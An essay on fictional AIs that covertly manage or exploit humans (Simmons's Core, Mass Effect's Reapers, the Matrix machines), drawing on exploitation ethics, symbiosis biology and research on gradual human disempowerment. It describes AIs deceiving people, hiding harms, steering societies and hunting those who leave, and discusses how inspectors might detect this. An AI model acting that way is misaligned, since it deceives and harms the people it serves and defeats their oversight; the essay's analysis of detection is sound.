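BioWare's game *Mass Effect* (2007) uses the same idea, but nobody's brain is tapped. Its civilisations cross the galaxy through mass relays, huge devices that hurl a ship from one star system to another. The relays belong to the Reapers, enormous sentient machines that return about every 50,000 years to wipe out the advanced civilisations. Everyone believes that an extinct people called the Protheans left the relays behind. One Reaper, Sovereign, tells the player's character, Commander Shepard, that by using the relays "your society develops along the paths we desire."

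The relays are so much better than any other way to travel that people settle where the relays lead and have little reason to develop an alternative. The galactic capital, a space station called the Citadel, is also a disguised relay. The Reapers plan to arrive through it, seize the government and its records, shut down the rest of the network and wipe out the people in each isolated system in turn.

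Between harvests, the Reapers take nothing through the relays. They steer civilizations by choosing where the relays lead, so an engineer who examined every relay in the galaxy for a hidden drain would find none. Under the definitions used here, the network is disguised management for thousands of years and prepares for an extraction at the end. The Core, by contrast, takes something on every trip through its portals.

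The game also shows the value of knowing how to build the technology. A few Prothean scientists who had worked out how to make a small relay survived the last harvest in hiding. They used their relay to reach the Citadel and sabotage the signal that would let the Reapers in. Shepard later takes the same route to stop Sovereign.

### Questions for an inspection

These stories suggest some questions to put to any system that machines supply.

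- Can people make one from raw materials? Merin's crew could install a portal but couldn't have made one. The Protheans could make a relay. A good test is to give human engineers a workshop and none of the supplier's parts.
- Can people inspect it with equipment that the supplier doesn't control? On a farcaster, even comparing two clocks fails this test. Otero i Besolí (2024), in *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, notes that citizens of the Hegemony have chips in their skulls that have become vital to how they perceive the world, so an inspector might have to start with his own head.
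- Who repairs it? Silent, insect-like creatures called keepers maintain the Citadel in *Mass Effect*, and the law forbids anyone to interfere with them. The Reapers had been counting on the keepers to open the way in.
- How long could people manage without it? The Hegemony could close one world's portals for a month and record what runs out first. That would be unpleasant, but far less so than finding out on two hundred worlds in one afternoon.
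- Who created the need for it? If the Consul is right about Old Earth, the supplier did. This takes historical records rather than instruments, and the supplier may be the one keeping them.

A government could get bad answers to all of these questions even if nobody had done anything wrong. For example, its engineers may have neglected an old skill because nobody wanted to pay for it. The questions only help an investigator decide where to search first.

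### Depending on something without being exploited

People depend on plenty of things they don't understand. Hardly anyone who has an operation could explain how the anaesthetic works, and nobody could make a telephone alone. Chachra's family and friends live all over the world, and she relied on cheap flights to see them. When air travel all but stopped in March 2020, she went fifteen months without a flight and saw the people closest to her only on a screen. She was about as cut off as a commuter from the Hegemony could be without leaving the planet, although the airlines had not been secretly exploiting her.

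One possible reply is that some humans do understand anaesthetics. Patients can ask a second doctor, regulators can test the drug, and a rival company can make it, so the society has the knowledge that each patient lacks. In the Hegemony, no human understands the portals, no rival makes them, and the only experts are the suppliers themselves. This difference makes the Hegemony's position much more dangerous than an airline passenger's.

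People's dependence on the portals still doesn't show that the Core is doing anything wrong. If an honest Core supplied the same portals, borrowed no brains and gave the best forecasts it could, people would move their bathrooms to Mare Infinitus just as eagerly, and their engineers would understand the portals just as little. Since people would come to depend on either an honest or a dishonest supplier, their dependence is little evidence of which one they have.

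How the supplier responds to the problem is slightly better evidence. An honest Core could publish its designs, train human engineers and encourage the Hegemony to keep a fleet of ships. Refusing would look suspicious, though the Core might have an innocent reason, such as a fear that somebody would turn the portals into weapons. If it agreed, it might still leave the important part out of the designs, so the offer would prove little until engineers had built a working portal from them.

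TV Tropes records an exchange in *The Fall of Hyperion* in which the Core's representative tells Gladstone that declaring war on the AIs would be like attacking a car after hearing about an accident. Gladstone jokes in reply that her grandfather once shot a car that wouldn't start. The representative's comparison is weak because a car has no plans for its driver, whereas the Core is an independent civilisation with plans of its own. People can reasonably depend on a car after checking its brakes, but to depend on the Core safely they would also need to know what it wants.

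### Losing influence with no plot

People might also lose control of their affairs without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about real AI, Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress could end in catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile machine. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of that work, ordinary competition gives firms and governments a reason to use it, and the people they no longer need lose much of their leverage.

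*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. In the pathway it maps, AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose paid work, and eventually they can't afford basic needs.

The argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind two such scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because customers with no income can't pay for the next generation of machines, and a failing state may not keep the power on. The decline might therefore stall or set off a reaction before it is complete. Even a decline that stopped halfway, though, could leave people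 with much less say than they had before.

Such a decline may happen without any AI secretly managing people, so an investigator cannot treat it as proof of disguised management. Suppose the honest Core's forecasts are so good that the Senate stops debating them, and shipyards close because everybody uses the portals. After a century, humans no longer decide much. Disguised management requires an AI that steers people, however, and every AI in this Hegemony has only answered the questions people put to it.

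The remedy would also be different if the Core were honest. Gladstone knew where her enemy was and could destroy it by blowing up the portals. With an honest Core, destroying them would cause the same suffering without defeating anyone. The Hegemony would need to rebuild what it had let go, with more ships, farms on the city worlds, and its own forecasters to check the Core's work. It could have started while it still trusted the Core, since those precautions would have been worth having whatever the Core intended.

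## Deciding whether shared benefit is still exploitation

On 10 April 1999, ten days after *The Matrix* opened in American cinemas, people on an internet mailing list were suggesting fixes to its plot. Jason Plog preferred to think of the human batteries as processors that the machines found useful. Jim F. (1999), in *Re*, replied that Simmons had used a similar idea, and that the film's writers might plausibly have borrowed and simplified it. He called the use of travellers' brains by Simmons's Core "a harmless, though unagreed-upon symbiosis".

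He made an exception for the cruciform, which he described as the Volatiles' device for slowly taking away people's minds while keeping their brains alive as processors. The portals didn't seem to trouble him, and it isn't obvious that they should, since a commuter who learned the truth would struggle to name anything she had lost.

Someone who thinks the Core wronged her anyway can check whether she ended up worse off, whether she got a fair share of the gains, whether she agreed, and whether the Core would have let her stop.

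### Worse off than what?

Some philosophers define exploitation as a harmful use of another person, which fits slavery well. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* came out in 1996, pointed out that this definition doesn't fit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates his point with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, so she is far better off than if the seller had never come by, but he has still taken unfair advantage of her. She is worse off only compared with a fair sale.

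Whether the commuter is worse off also depends on the comparison. She is better off than in a Hegemony without portals, no worse off than in one whose portals tapped nobody, and worse off than in one where the Core compensated people for what it used. The last comparison requires deciding what the Core owed her, so a full check for harm requires a judgment about what would have been fair.

The captives in *The Matrix* are harder to classify. Living in a pod and dreaming of 1999 may be better than starving under a black sky, and Cypher, at least, prefers it. But it looks much worse than a peace in which the victorious machines freed people and shared their fusion power. If the machines gain nothing from the pods, as some fan theories imply, "exploitation" is the wrong word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "oppression" for depriving people of freedom they are entitled to, and calls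 it exploitation as well only if the oppressor gains from it.

### A valley where everyone gains

The farming valley with the brain-tapping earpieces shows how both sides can gain while one gains unfairly. Suppose an earpiece saves a farmer 300 coins' worth of crops a year and costs the machine 20 coins to supply. The machine runs calculations in the farmer's sleeping brain that are worth 500 coins to it and cost the farmer 10 coins in extra food, because a busy brain uses more energy. The farmer comes out 290 coins ahead and the machine 480.

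Suppose the farmers know about the tapping and several machines compete to rent sleeping brains. The rent might settle at 200 coins a year.

| Arrangement | Farmer's yearly gain | Machine's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| No earpieces | 0 | 0 |
| Secret tapping, no rent | 290 | 480 |
| Equal split (rent of 95) | 385 | 385 |
| Open market (rent of 200) | 490 | 280 |

On Wertheimer's account, the fair price is what a competitive market would produce if neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. The secret arrangement leaves the farmer 290 coins better off than he would be without it, but 200 coins short of a fair deal by that standard. He gets no rent because he doesn't know he is supplying anything.

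Requiring an equal split gives strange results, though it looks like a simpler standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the hiker values her life at $1 million. She then gets 99.9% of the gains from the sale and the water seller 0.1%, so if taking the larger share were exploitation, she would be exploiting him.

Wertheimer's standard has weak points too. Knowing more than a customer isn't always unfair, since professors charge students for their knowledge. Deception is a clearer wrong, and the machine in the valley is deceiving its wearers. The market price could also be very low if there were far more sleeping brains than the machines needed, because farmers would undercut one another until the rent barely covered the 10 coins of food. The Core has billions of travellers to draw on, so it might owe each of them almost nothing. In that case, Jim F. would be nearly right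 about the money, and any serious complaint would have to be about something other than money.

### How the bargain came about

A deal that looks fair can depend on an earlier wrong. A tourist whose hotel room has just been burgled may have to sell her phone for far less than it's worth because she needs cash tonight. On Hillel Steiner's theory, exploitation requires an earlier injustice like this, which lets one side gain more and the other gain less than they otherwise would. If the Consul is right that the Core helped plan the death of Old Earth, that crime made the refugees eager for portals, and terms they would have gladly accepted aren't fair just because they would have accepted them.

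Matt Zwolinski gives less weight to how someone came to need help. He argues that a rescuer who demands everything a stranded traveller owns is exploiting her even if she got lost through her own poor planning. On this view, an investigator who cleared the Core of blame for the loss of Old Earth would still have to examine the terms on which it helped humans.

In *The Matrix*, the history favours the machines, which might claim the pods as compensation for the human attack. That argument could count against the generation that fought the war, but it's hard to see how it counts against someone who was born in a pod long afterwards and has never known that his world is simulated.

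The economist John Roemer proposed testing for exploitation by imagining that a group withdraws from society. Roughly, the group is exploited if it would do better by leaving with its proper share of the assets while those left behind would do worse. Roemer also required that the others dominate the group. If the people of the Hegemony left with only what they could build themselves, they would have the Hawking drive but many would run short of food, so they would do worse. If they left with a share of everything, including the knowledge of how to make portals, they would keep their travel and lose only the Core's use of their brains. The result therefore depends on whether humans have any claim to the Core's inventions, which is roughly the question the two sides would already be disputing.

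### Whether a harmless use wrongs anybody

Some philosophers defend the non-worseness claim, which holds that if you have every right to leave someone alone, dealing with them can't be morally worse than leaving them alone, as long as you both gain, you both agree and nobody else suffers. A trader who sells generators at high prices after a hurricane does more for the victims than the people who stay at home, so it seems odd to blame only the trader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, and that anyone who accepts it can blame the people who stayed at home more, rather than excuse the trader.

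Even this lenient principle doesn't cover the Core, because the commuters never agreed to let it use their brains. The Core could have appealed to the principle if it had been honest with them and rented their brains with their consent, even if it paid too little.

The Core's defender therefore needs the stronger claim that using what belongs to people doesn't wrong them if it leaves them no worse off, even if they never agreed to it. This seems right in some cases, such as when a man reads on his porch by the light from a neighbour's window. But suppose he also drives the neighbour's car every night, pays for the wear and returns it before dawn with a full tank. Most owners would be furious even if they made a small profit, because they think it's up to them who drives the car. A commuter has at least as good a claim to decide who uses her brain.

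Anyone who believes that only harm can be wrong will attribute the owner's anger to the risk of a crash, and the argument may end in a stalemate there. The Core's silence is still odd, because it talks to the Hegemony's leaders all the time and could have asked. Many commuters would probably have agreed to give up a painless hundredth of a second in exchange for interstellar travel. The Core most likely didn't ask because some would have refused and others would have asked for payment.

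On Benjamin Ferguson's account, an exploiter gains unfairly and also believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. Secrecy is some evidence of that belief but not proof, since the Core might have hidden the tapping to protect its home from attack.

Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that exploiting someone means making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This isn't wrong by definition, though people usually find it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. The commuters' vulnerability is their ignorance. A senator who found out that the Core had been using her brain for calculations while she walked to a vote might feel degraded even if she were materially no worse off.

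Wood also warned that a ban on exploitation risks "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Gladstone did that to a great many people when she destroyed the portals. The Core may still have been treating them unfairly, but proving exploitation doesn't settle what to do about it.

### Mutualists and parasites

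"Symbiosis" is a biological term for close relationships between species, including harmful ones. Biologists classify these relationships by whether each species benefits or is harmed, not by fairness or consent. Rachael Brown, a philosopher, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, explain the main categories in an article that ScienceAlert republished. A parasite benefits while harming its host, as head lice do when they feed on blood and cause itching. In a mutualism both species benefit, as when gut bacteria feed on passing nutrients and improve their host's digestion and immunity. Biologists also recognise commensalism, in which one species benefits and the other is more or less unaffected.

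The Core's tapping could fall into any of these categories, depending on what the biologist includes. If the biologist considers only the tapping and accepts Jim F.'s account, it is commensalism. If the portals are included, the relationship is mutualism. If the tapping also harms the host in a way nobody has noticed, that part of the relationship is parasitic, even though the whole still benefits the host.

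Mixed cases are common on coral reefs. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats dead skin, loose scales and parasites off larger fish, which benefit from the cleaning. Sometimes the wrasse cheats and bites the fish it is cleaning. That fish may chase the wrasse or stop visiting, which biologists call policing. Brown and Brooks conclude that a host needs to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, usually by withdrawing its service.

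The client fish has the advantage of feeling the bite. A farcaster passenger can't police the Core in the same way, because nothing hurts.

### The Core's ancestors

In *The Rise of Endymion*, Simmons traces the Core's ancestry to Tierra, a real program that the ecologist Tom Ray wrote in the early 1990s. In Tierra, short pieces of code copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space. Ray started it with a single organism of 80 instructions. Organisms of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and survived by running their larger neighbours' copying code.

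These parasites did their hosts very little direct harm. A parasite ran its host's code, but it used its own share of processor time and left the code intact. But the parasites were shorter, so they copied themselves faster and filled memory that the hosts' offspring would have needed. A host examined alone would have seemed fine even as parasites crowded out its kind. Later, some hosts evolved that parasites couldn't use, and then others evolved that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

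Simmons has the Core evolve from creatures like these, which explains why his AIs look for somebody else's machinery to run on. It also suggests that a use that looks harmless should be examined again across the whole population. Losing an instant does not harm a commuter, but the computation taken from billions of commuters helps build a god that may have no place for them.

The Core's ancestry alone doesn't prove that it exploits humans, though. Brown and Brooks note that mutualists can evolve into parasites and vice versa. The Stables, who want to go on living with humans, have the same ancestors as the Volatiles.

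The choice of ancestor fits what Simmons said in BookPage's interview *World-class maker of worlds* (1997), when the book came out. Artificial life intrigued him "more than just intelligence", and he described a new life form arising in the datasphere and coming into a living relation with humanity, though he denied that the books were prophecy. This interest in artificial life may be why the Core behaves more like an organism that has found a good host than a computer with a bad goal.

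### Smartphones as parasites

In a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Brown and Brooks applied these categories to smartphones. They argue that smartphones started out as mutualists, because people used them to find their way and stay in touch. Then some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. These apps keep people scrolling, and the makers use the resulting data to hold users' attention better. The harms to users include lost sleep, weaker offline friendships and mood disorders.

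Some criteria from their argument would also apply to a portal or an earpiece. One is whether the device works against its user's goals. In the Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown says that phones often thwart their users' stated goals to achieve those of the companies. A man who picks up his phone to pay a bill and puts it down an hour later has evidence of this. A farcaster would easily pass this test, since it takes its passengers exactly where they want to go.

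Another criterion is who gains more. Brown grants that phones have greatly helped people with disabilities and diabetes. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, she says the difficulty is that "you feel like you're gaining something the whole time". If she is right, a person's sense of benefiting is poor evidence of who gains more. The citizens of the Hegemony, for example, would all have said they benefited from the portals.

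The paper's title asks whether phones are parasites or parts of our minds. The second idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that tools such as notebooks can become part of a person's thinking. Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds* quotes Clark: "Interference with my phone is like giving me some brain damage." He was criticising the fashion for giving up smartphones rather than answering Brown and Brooks, but his view suggests a reply to them. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, losing it harms the owner, whereas a host benefits from losing a parasite.

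The reply works against people who want to throw their phones away, but Brown doesn't recommend that, and the reply doesn't show that the phone serves its owner. If a device is part of someone's mind, a company that can redirect it intrudes on that person more deeply than a louse could. Downes (2025) reads the paper as taking a middle position in which phones are "symbiotic partners" that reflect their makers' goals as well as their users' and bring both benefits and harms, a description that would also fit the Core's portals.

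### The gift of the cruciform

In the last two novels, the Core offers resurrection, a much greater benefit than fast travel. Lenar Hoyt, a priest from *Hyperion*, carries two cruciforms, the crosses that revive the dead. One is his own and the other belongs to another priest, Paul Duré. The early carriers became duller with every revival. By the time of *Endymion*, the Church has a version that brings people back with their minds intact, and Hoyt is Pope. The Church rules most human worlds through the Pax. The Church's followers don't know that the cross comes from the Core, which they believe was destroyed along with the portals. The A.V. Club's *Dan Simmons* describes the arrangement as a secret pact between the Church and the AIs.

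An ordinary carrier would have to consider this the best deal in history. Carriers can see that it requires obedience to the Church, but the harm stays hidden until *The Rise of Endymion*. There Raul Endymion, the narrator and Aenea's companion, learns that the Core kills humans whenever it needs more neural processing power. Each resurrection also draws energy from the Void Which Binds and permanently damages it.

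Simmons warned readers to expect something like this. In Locus' *Dan Simmons* (1997), he said the final book would give "a clear perspective on what was going on" in the earlier three. Jim F. was writing only about the first two, in which the harm done by the cross was obvious. The Core later removed the symptom that revealed the parasite.

The Core kills carriers of the cross, but it doesn't leave all of them worse off. A woman who would have died at 80 and is now 300 has gained a great deal, even if the Core caused some of her deaths. Someone the Core kills and never revives is clearly worse off. The damage to the Void harms everyone, including people who refused the cross and an alien race that also uses the Void, so the non-worseness claim would fail here even if every carrier had agreed.

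In terms of fairness, a carrier is like the hiker in the desert. She values her life above anything the Core could take from her, so by her own reckoning she gets most of the gains. But the Core can demand almost anything in return, because nobody else offers resurrection. Wertheimer's market would need a second supplier and a buyer who isn't dying.

The carriers kneel in a church and consent to resurrection from God's representatives, but they haven't agreed to work for the Core, any more than a patient who agrees to an operation has agreed to let the surgeon keep a kidney. Pope Hoyt and his Secretary of State, Cardinal Lourdusamy, know about the pact and could claim to have agreed on everyone's behalf. They are poor trustees, since the cross keeps Hoyt on the papal throne for one reign after another. Simmons told BookPage that power over others almost always corrupts those who hold it,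 and that this has been especially tragic for religions.

The novel comes close to showing what carriers would have said if they had known the terms. When Aenea dies, her thoughts reach most of humanity through the Void, and people on many worlds rebel against the Pax and the Core. But they learned the terms by sharing her mind as she was tortured, and a calmer explanation might have persuaded some of them to keep their crosses.

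The Core's attitude to people leaving the arrangement is much less ambiguous. People who drink Aenea's blood in her communion can no longer carry a cruciform. The Core sends Nemes, a killer it built for the purpose, to hunt Aenea down, whereas a partner confident of its bargain could have tolerated a few departures.

### What a carrier could find out

Suppose a clerk in the Pax suspects that someone other than God has an interest in his cross. He can judge for himself what he gains from it, and he can list the costs he notices. But the list leaves out any cost he can't detect, and the Core has already removed the one that would have been easiest to notice, the loss of intelligence.

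The clerk could look for hidden harm in the death records. If accidents kill one carrier in a thousand each year and the Core secretly kills one more in a thousand, the death rate doubles, and a comparison with people who have no cross might reveal the increase. But the Church runs the resurrections, so it presumably keeps the records too. Few people would investigate a fatal fall when the victim is back at work the following week. The clerk has no way to discover the harm to the Void, because nobody has told him that resurrection uses it.

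Fairness is even harder to judge. To work out a fair price for the use of his brain, he needs to know how much the Core uses it, what the results are worth to the Core and what the next best processor would cost. Only the Core knows any of this. The machine in the valley could tell the farmers that their brain time is worth 15 coins a year instead of 500, and they would have no market to check the price against.

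He can partly check consent, since he remembers what the priest told him and can ask other carriers what they were told. If he found a use that nobody had mentioned, he would know they hadn't agreed to it. Until he finds one, every carrier will honestly say they chose the cross freely.

A clerk doesn't need to know what the Core takes to see how the Church treats people who want to give up the cross. Father de Soya, a Pax captain whom the Church orders to help wipe out the Ousters, mutinies over the murder of Ouster children and later renounces his own cross. A clerk who followed de Soya's career, or heard that the fleet was chasing a girl across several star systems, could reasonably wonder why the Church went so far to protect a free gift.

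## Testing whether people can leave, refuse or rebel

The clerk in the Pax learned something about his cross by following the career of a captain who gave his up. Anyone who suspects that machines are secretly using people can do the same by finding out what happened to those who refused them. A machine that wants nothing from people has little reason to object when they leave, but a machine that is using them can also let them go for its own purposes.

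### The people who live without the Core

The Ousters' ancestors moved into deep space instead of settling the worlds that became the Hegemony. The Ousters live in swarms, which are migrating fleets of ships, farms and hollowed-out asteroids, and they have altered their bodies to suit life in space. Some have enormous wings that catch sunlight. The Ousters don't use farcasters, and the Core doesn't advise their leaders.

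This makes the Ousters the nearest thing in the novels to the untreated group in a medical trial. If the Core is doing something to the Hegemony that nobody can see from the inside, the Hegemony's citizens ought to differ from the Ousters. The Consul, who has dealt with both, complains in *Hyperion* that the Hegemony lives on copies of Old Earth's culture while the Ousters explore new kinds of art, ethics and biology. A Core that wanted docile customers might well discourage novelty, so the contrast could be a sign that the Core is secretly managing the Hegemony.

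It could also be a sign of comfort. People who can easily visit other planets have less need to invent things than people who farm comets. The Ousters are also descended from people who wanted to leave, so they may always have been more adventurous. Doctors deal with this problem by deciding at random who gets a drug. The Hegemony can't decide at random who becomes an Ouster, but the farming valley could run this kind of trial with its earpieces. If the council drew fifty names by lot and those farmers went without earpieces for a year, any large difference between them and their neighbours would probably come from the earpieces.

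The Ousters show that humans can live without the Core, but they never got their food through portals. An office worker on Tau Ceti Center does, so the Ousters' example doesn't show that she could start living without the Core tomorrow.

The Core's response to the Ousters reveals more than Ouster culture does. In the second novel, the Core is behind an invasion that everyone blames on the Ousters, and in the last two, the Pax hunts them with ships that the Core supplied. As a supplier of portals, the Core loses nothing when people who never used portals carry on without them, so its hostility needs another explanation. That explanation could be innocent, since the Ousters are armed and have fought the Hegemony on the world of Bressia, and an honest ally might side with its customers.

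Humans do much of the visible fighting in both periods, so citizens see admirals and priests making war on barbarians and never see the Core punish anyone for living without it. An investigator studying how a machine treats people who leave therefore has to ask who armed their attackers.

The Ousters have escaped extraction by the Core, which uses none of their brains and gives them no advice. But the Core still interferes by repeatedly trying to have them killed.

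### The Architect's account of Zion

For most of the first two *Matrix* films, Zion looks much like an Ouster swarm, a free people whom the machines want to destroy. Near the end of *The Matrix Reloaded*, Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, who tells him what Zion is for.

The Architect says that the first Matrix was perfect and that it failed. According to *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, Agent Smith had already told Morpheus that nobody suffered in it and that "no one would accept the program." The Architect then rebuilt the simulation to reflect human history, including its cruelty, and that failed too. Another program, which the machines had made to study the human mind, found the solution. Nearly everyone would accept the simulation if they had a choice, even if they were hardly aware of choosing. This program is the Oracle, whom the rebels know as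 a kindly woman who tells them their futures.

People usually quote the share who accept as nearly 99%, though the blog r6.ca gives 99.9%. The Architect doesn't explain what the choice is. The blogger suggests, with a smirk, that it is voting.

The few who refuse would eventually bring down the system if the machines did nothing, so the machines let some of them get out and gather in the city of Zion. When the city grows large enough to be dangerous, the machines destroy it and kill everyone there. They have done this five times and are about to do it again.

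The One, the saviour the rebels believe Neo to be, is part of the procedure. He carries code that he must return to the Source, the machines' central computer, so that the Matrix can restart. He then chooses 23 people from the Matrix, 16 women and 7 men, to found the next Zion.

The Architect shows Neo two doors, one to the Source and one back into the Matrix, where Trinity, the crew member he loves, is about to die. According to Fandom's *Architect*, the threat is that if the One stays away from the Source, the Matrix will crash and kill everyone connected to it, and with Zion also destroyed, humanity would die out. All five of Neo's predecessors went to the Source, but Neo goes to save Trinity.

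If the Architect is telling the truth, Zion's founding legend is partly accurate. In the first film, Morpheus tells Neo about a man born inside the Matrix who could change it as he liked and who freed the first of Zion's people. That man would be the previous One. He did free them, but Zion's people have forgotten that the machines required him to.

A citizen of Zion could have found grounds for suspicion with some arithmetic. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the machines send 250,000 Sentinels, their flying killing machines, one for every person in the city, and Morpheus says the war has lasted a hundred years. A founding group of 23 that grew by 4% a year, about the fastest that births alone could manage, would number fewer than 1,200 after a century. Nearly everyone in Zion must therefore have come out of a pod or have an ancestor who did.

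Zion's people know this, since many of them have sockets in the backs of their necks, but they seem less curious about how they got out. After Neo takes the red pill that Morpheus offers him, a machine finds him awake in his pod, unplugs him and flushes him down a drain into the water, where Morpheus's ship picks him up. If the machines had wanted to stop people escaping this way, they could have blocked the drain.

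Most people who refuse the simulation can't have reached Zion. Smith speaks of billions of captives. If there are two billion, then 20 million people refuse at a rate of 1%, and two million at a rate of 0.1%. Zion has room for a quarter of a million, so at best one in eight gets out. The Architect doesn't tell Neo what happens to the others.

### What the Oracle does for each side

The Oracle, a program that helped to build the simulation, also gives the rebels their strategy, even though they have been out of the simulation for a century. She prophesies that the One will return and end the war, so Morpheus spends years looking for him. The prophecy keeps the rebels hopeful and brings the One to the Source when the machines need him there. At the end of *The Matrix Reloaded*, Neo tells Morpheus that the prophecy was a lie and another system of control.

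The Oracle turns out to have her own plan to end the war. She tells Trinity that Trinity will fall in love with the One. The Architect's threat worked on the earlier Ones because they cared about humanity in general, but it fails on Neo because he cares most about Trinity. At the end of *The Matrix Revolutions*, the Architect complains that the Oracle has played a dangerous game, and he agrees to free anyone who wants to leave the Matrix.

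Zion benefits from the Oracle's advice, but she never lets its people decide whether to take part in the plan. She wishes them well, but she is secretly managing them. An investigator who noted only that the rebels prospered when they listened to her might conclude that they had chosen wisely.

### A rebellion the machines can afford

A surviving opposition is evidence against a crude tyrant, which would probably have crushed it, but it doesn't prove that people are free, because a machine that manages them might keep the opposition as an outlet for dissent. Suppose a rebel city would survive for a century 95% of the time under a machine that leaves people alone, 5% of the time under a crude tyrant, and 90% of the time under a manager that uses the city as an outlet. If the city lasts the century, the odds against the tyrant, compared with the machine that leaves people alone, become nineteen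 times longer. The odds against the manager barely change, because 95% and 90% are almost the same.

These figures are invented, but any patient manager would produce a similar result. Zion's survival rules out machines that kill every rebel on sight, but not machines that find it easier to gather their opponents in one place, let them recruit the restless and deal with them all at once.

An opposition gives better evidence of independence when it wins something the machines would rather have kept. Zion does this once, in *The Matrix Revolutions*. Its defences are failing when Smith, now a rogue program, copies himself over everyone in the Matrix. The machines can't stop him without Neo, who offers his help in exchange for peace. Zion had fought for a century, but it got its truce because the machines finally needed something from a human that they couldn't take.

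### Longing as a source of power

*The Matrix Resurrections* takes place sixty years later. The truce held for a long time, and so many people left the Matrix that the machines ran short of power and fought one another over the rest. Some attacked Zion to put its people back into pods, while others helped the survivors build a new city, Io, where humans and machines live together. The shortage is the best evidence in the series that people were really leaving, because the machines probably wouldn't have planned an escape that started a civil war among them.

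A program called the Analyst solved the shortage. He persuaded his superiors to rebuild the bodies of Neo and Trinity, who had both died, and discovered that the whole Matrix produced more energy when he manipulated them, and the most when he kept them near each other but never together. Neo becomes Thomas Anderson again, now a famous video game designer. Trinity becomes Tiffany, a married mother who uses the same coffee shop. The Analyst explains that people yearn for what they don't have and dread losing what they do, and he uses both feelings to run his Matrix.

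Longing adds no energy to a captive's food, so the energy sums work no better than they did in Morpheus's account. But in the Analyst's Matrix, every change to the couple's feelings also changes how much energy the machines collect. In the old Matrix, the machines steered people to keep them still, and they drew the same heat whether a captive dreamed of an office or a beach. The machine in the farming valley could also draw energy from the feelings it causes if its earpieces ran on fear. A false forecast of hail would both keep the farmers off the pass and charge the earpieces.

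An investigator could then catch both activities with one set of measurements. If the energy yield rose whenever Anderson saw Tiffany and fell when either of them felt settled, the investigator would know what the machines were taking and why they were steering the pair.

Anderson cannot take those measurements. When he notices something is wrong, he tells his therapist, who is the Analyst and prescribes blue pills to suppress his memories. He has also turned those memories into a successful game called *The Matrix*, so anyone who told him the truth would sound like a fan of the game.

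Late in the film, Neo offers to return to his pod if he can't persuade Trinity to leave the Matrix, and the Analyst agrees. When she remembers who she is and chooses to go, the Analyst tries to kill her. Before that, the offer would have looked fair to anyone watching, because people can't tell whether an exit works until somebody uses it.

### Cypher asks to go back

Cypher's wish to return to the simulation might seem to count strongly in the machines' favour, because he knows the truth about it. Over dinner there, he tells Smith that he knows his steak isn't real and that, after nine years outside, he prefers ignorance. He asks to come back rich and important, with no memory of having left, and offers to betray Morpheus in return. According to Wikipedia's *List of Matrix series characters*, he then shoots Tank, who runs the ship's controls, murders Tank's brother Dozer, and kills Apoc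 and Switch by unplugging them. He is about to unplug Neo when the wounded Tank kills him.

Cypher is a murderer, but he reasonably complains that Morpheus tricked the crew into leaving the Matrix, and that they would have refused the red pill if he had told them what was outside. Morpheus does offer Neo the pill without mentioning the war, the food or the cold, and says that nobody can be told what the Matrix is. Cypher also says he isn't free on the ship, because he spends his days following Morpheus's orders. Some people may therefore be in Zion only because they didn't know what they were choosing, just as some captives stay in the Matrix only because they don't know they could leave.

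Cypher's wish to return to the Matrix shows that someone who has tried both lives can prefer the simulated one. It doesn't show that the machines treat their captives fairly, because his alternative is life on a ship that the machines are hunting. He also wants to forget. If Smith had kept the bargain, Cypher would have been rich and content, with no memory of the machines, and a survey of people in the Matrix would have counted him as satisfied.

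### The man in the black jacket

Researchers have put a version of Cypher's choice to real people. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its user any experience she wanted while she floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and he thought this showed that they care about more than how their lives feel.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe de Brigard (2010) suspected that people might simply dislike giving up the life they have. He tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the opening of his story, in which the doorbell rings on a Saturday morning and a tall man in a black jacket and sunglasses introduces himself as Mr. Smith. He explains that the reader was plugged into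 the machine by mistake, apologises and asks whether they would like to leave.

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard gave the story to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy and varied what Mr. Smith told them about their real lives. A second neutral version said only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known.

| What Mr. Smith says about real life | Students who chose reality |
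|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is nothing like their life so far | 41% |

Few people want to wake up in prison, which is unsurprising. It is stranger that half the students in the Monaco scenario turned down a life that was both real and rich. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and also mentions risk aversion in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

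*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports only 24 students for each version, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The prison result, 3 students out of 24, is much harder to attribute to chance.

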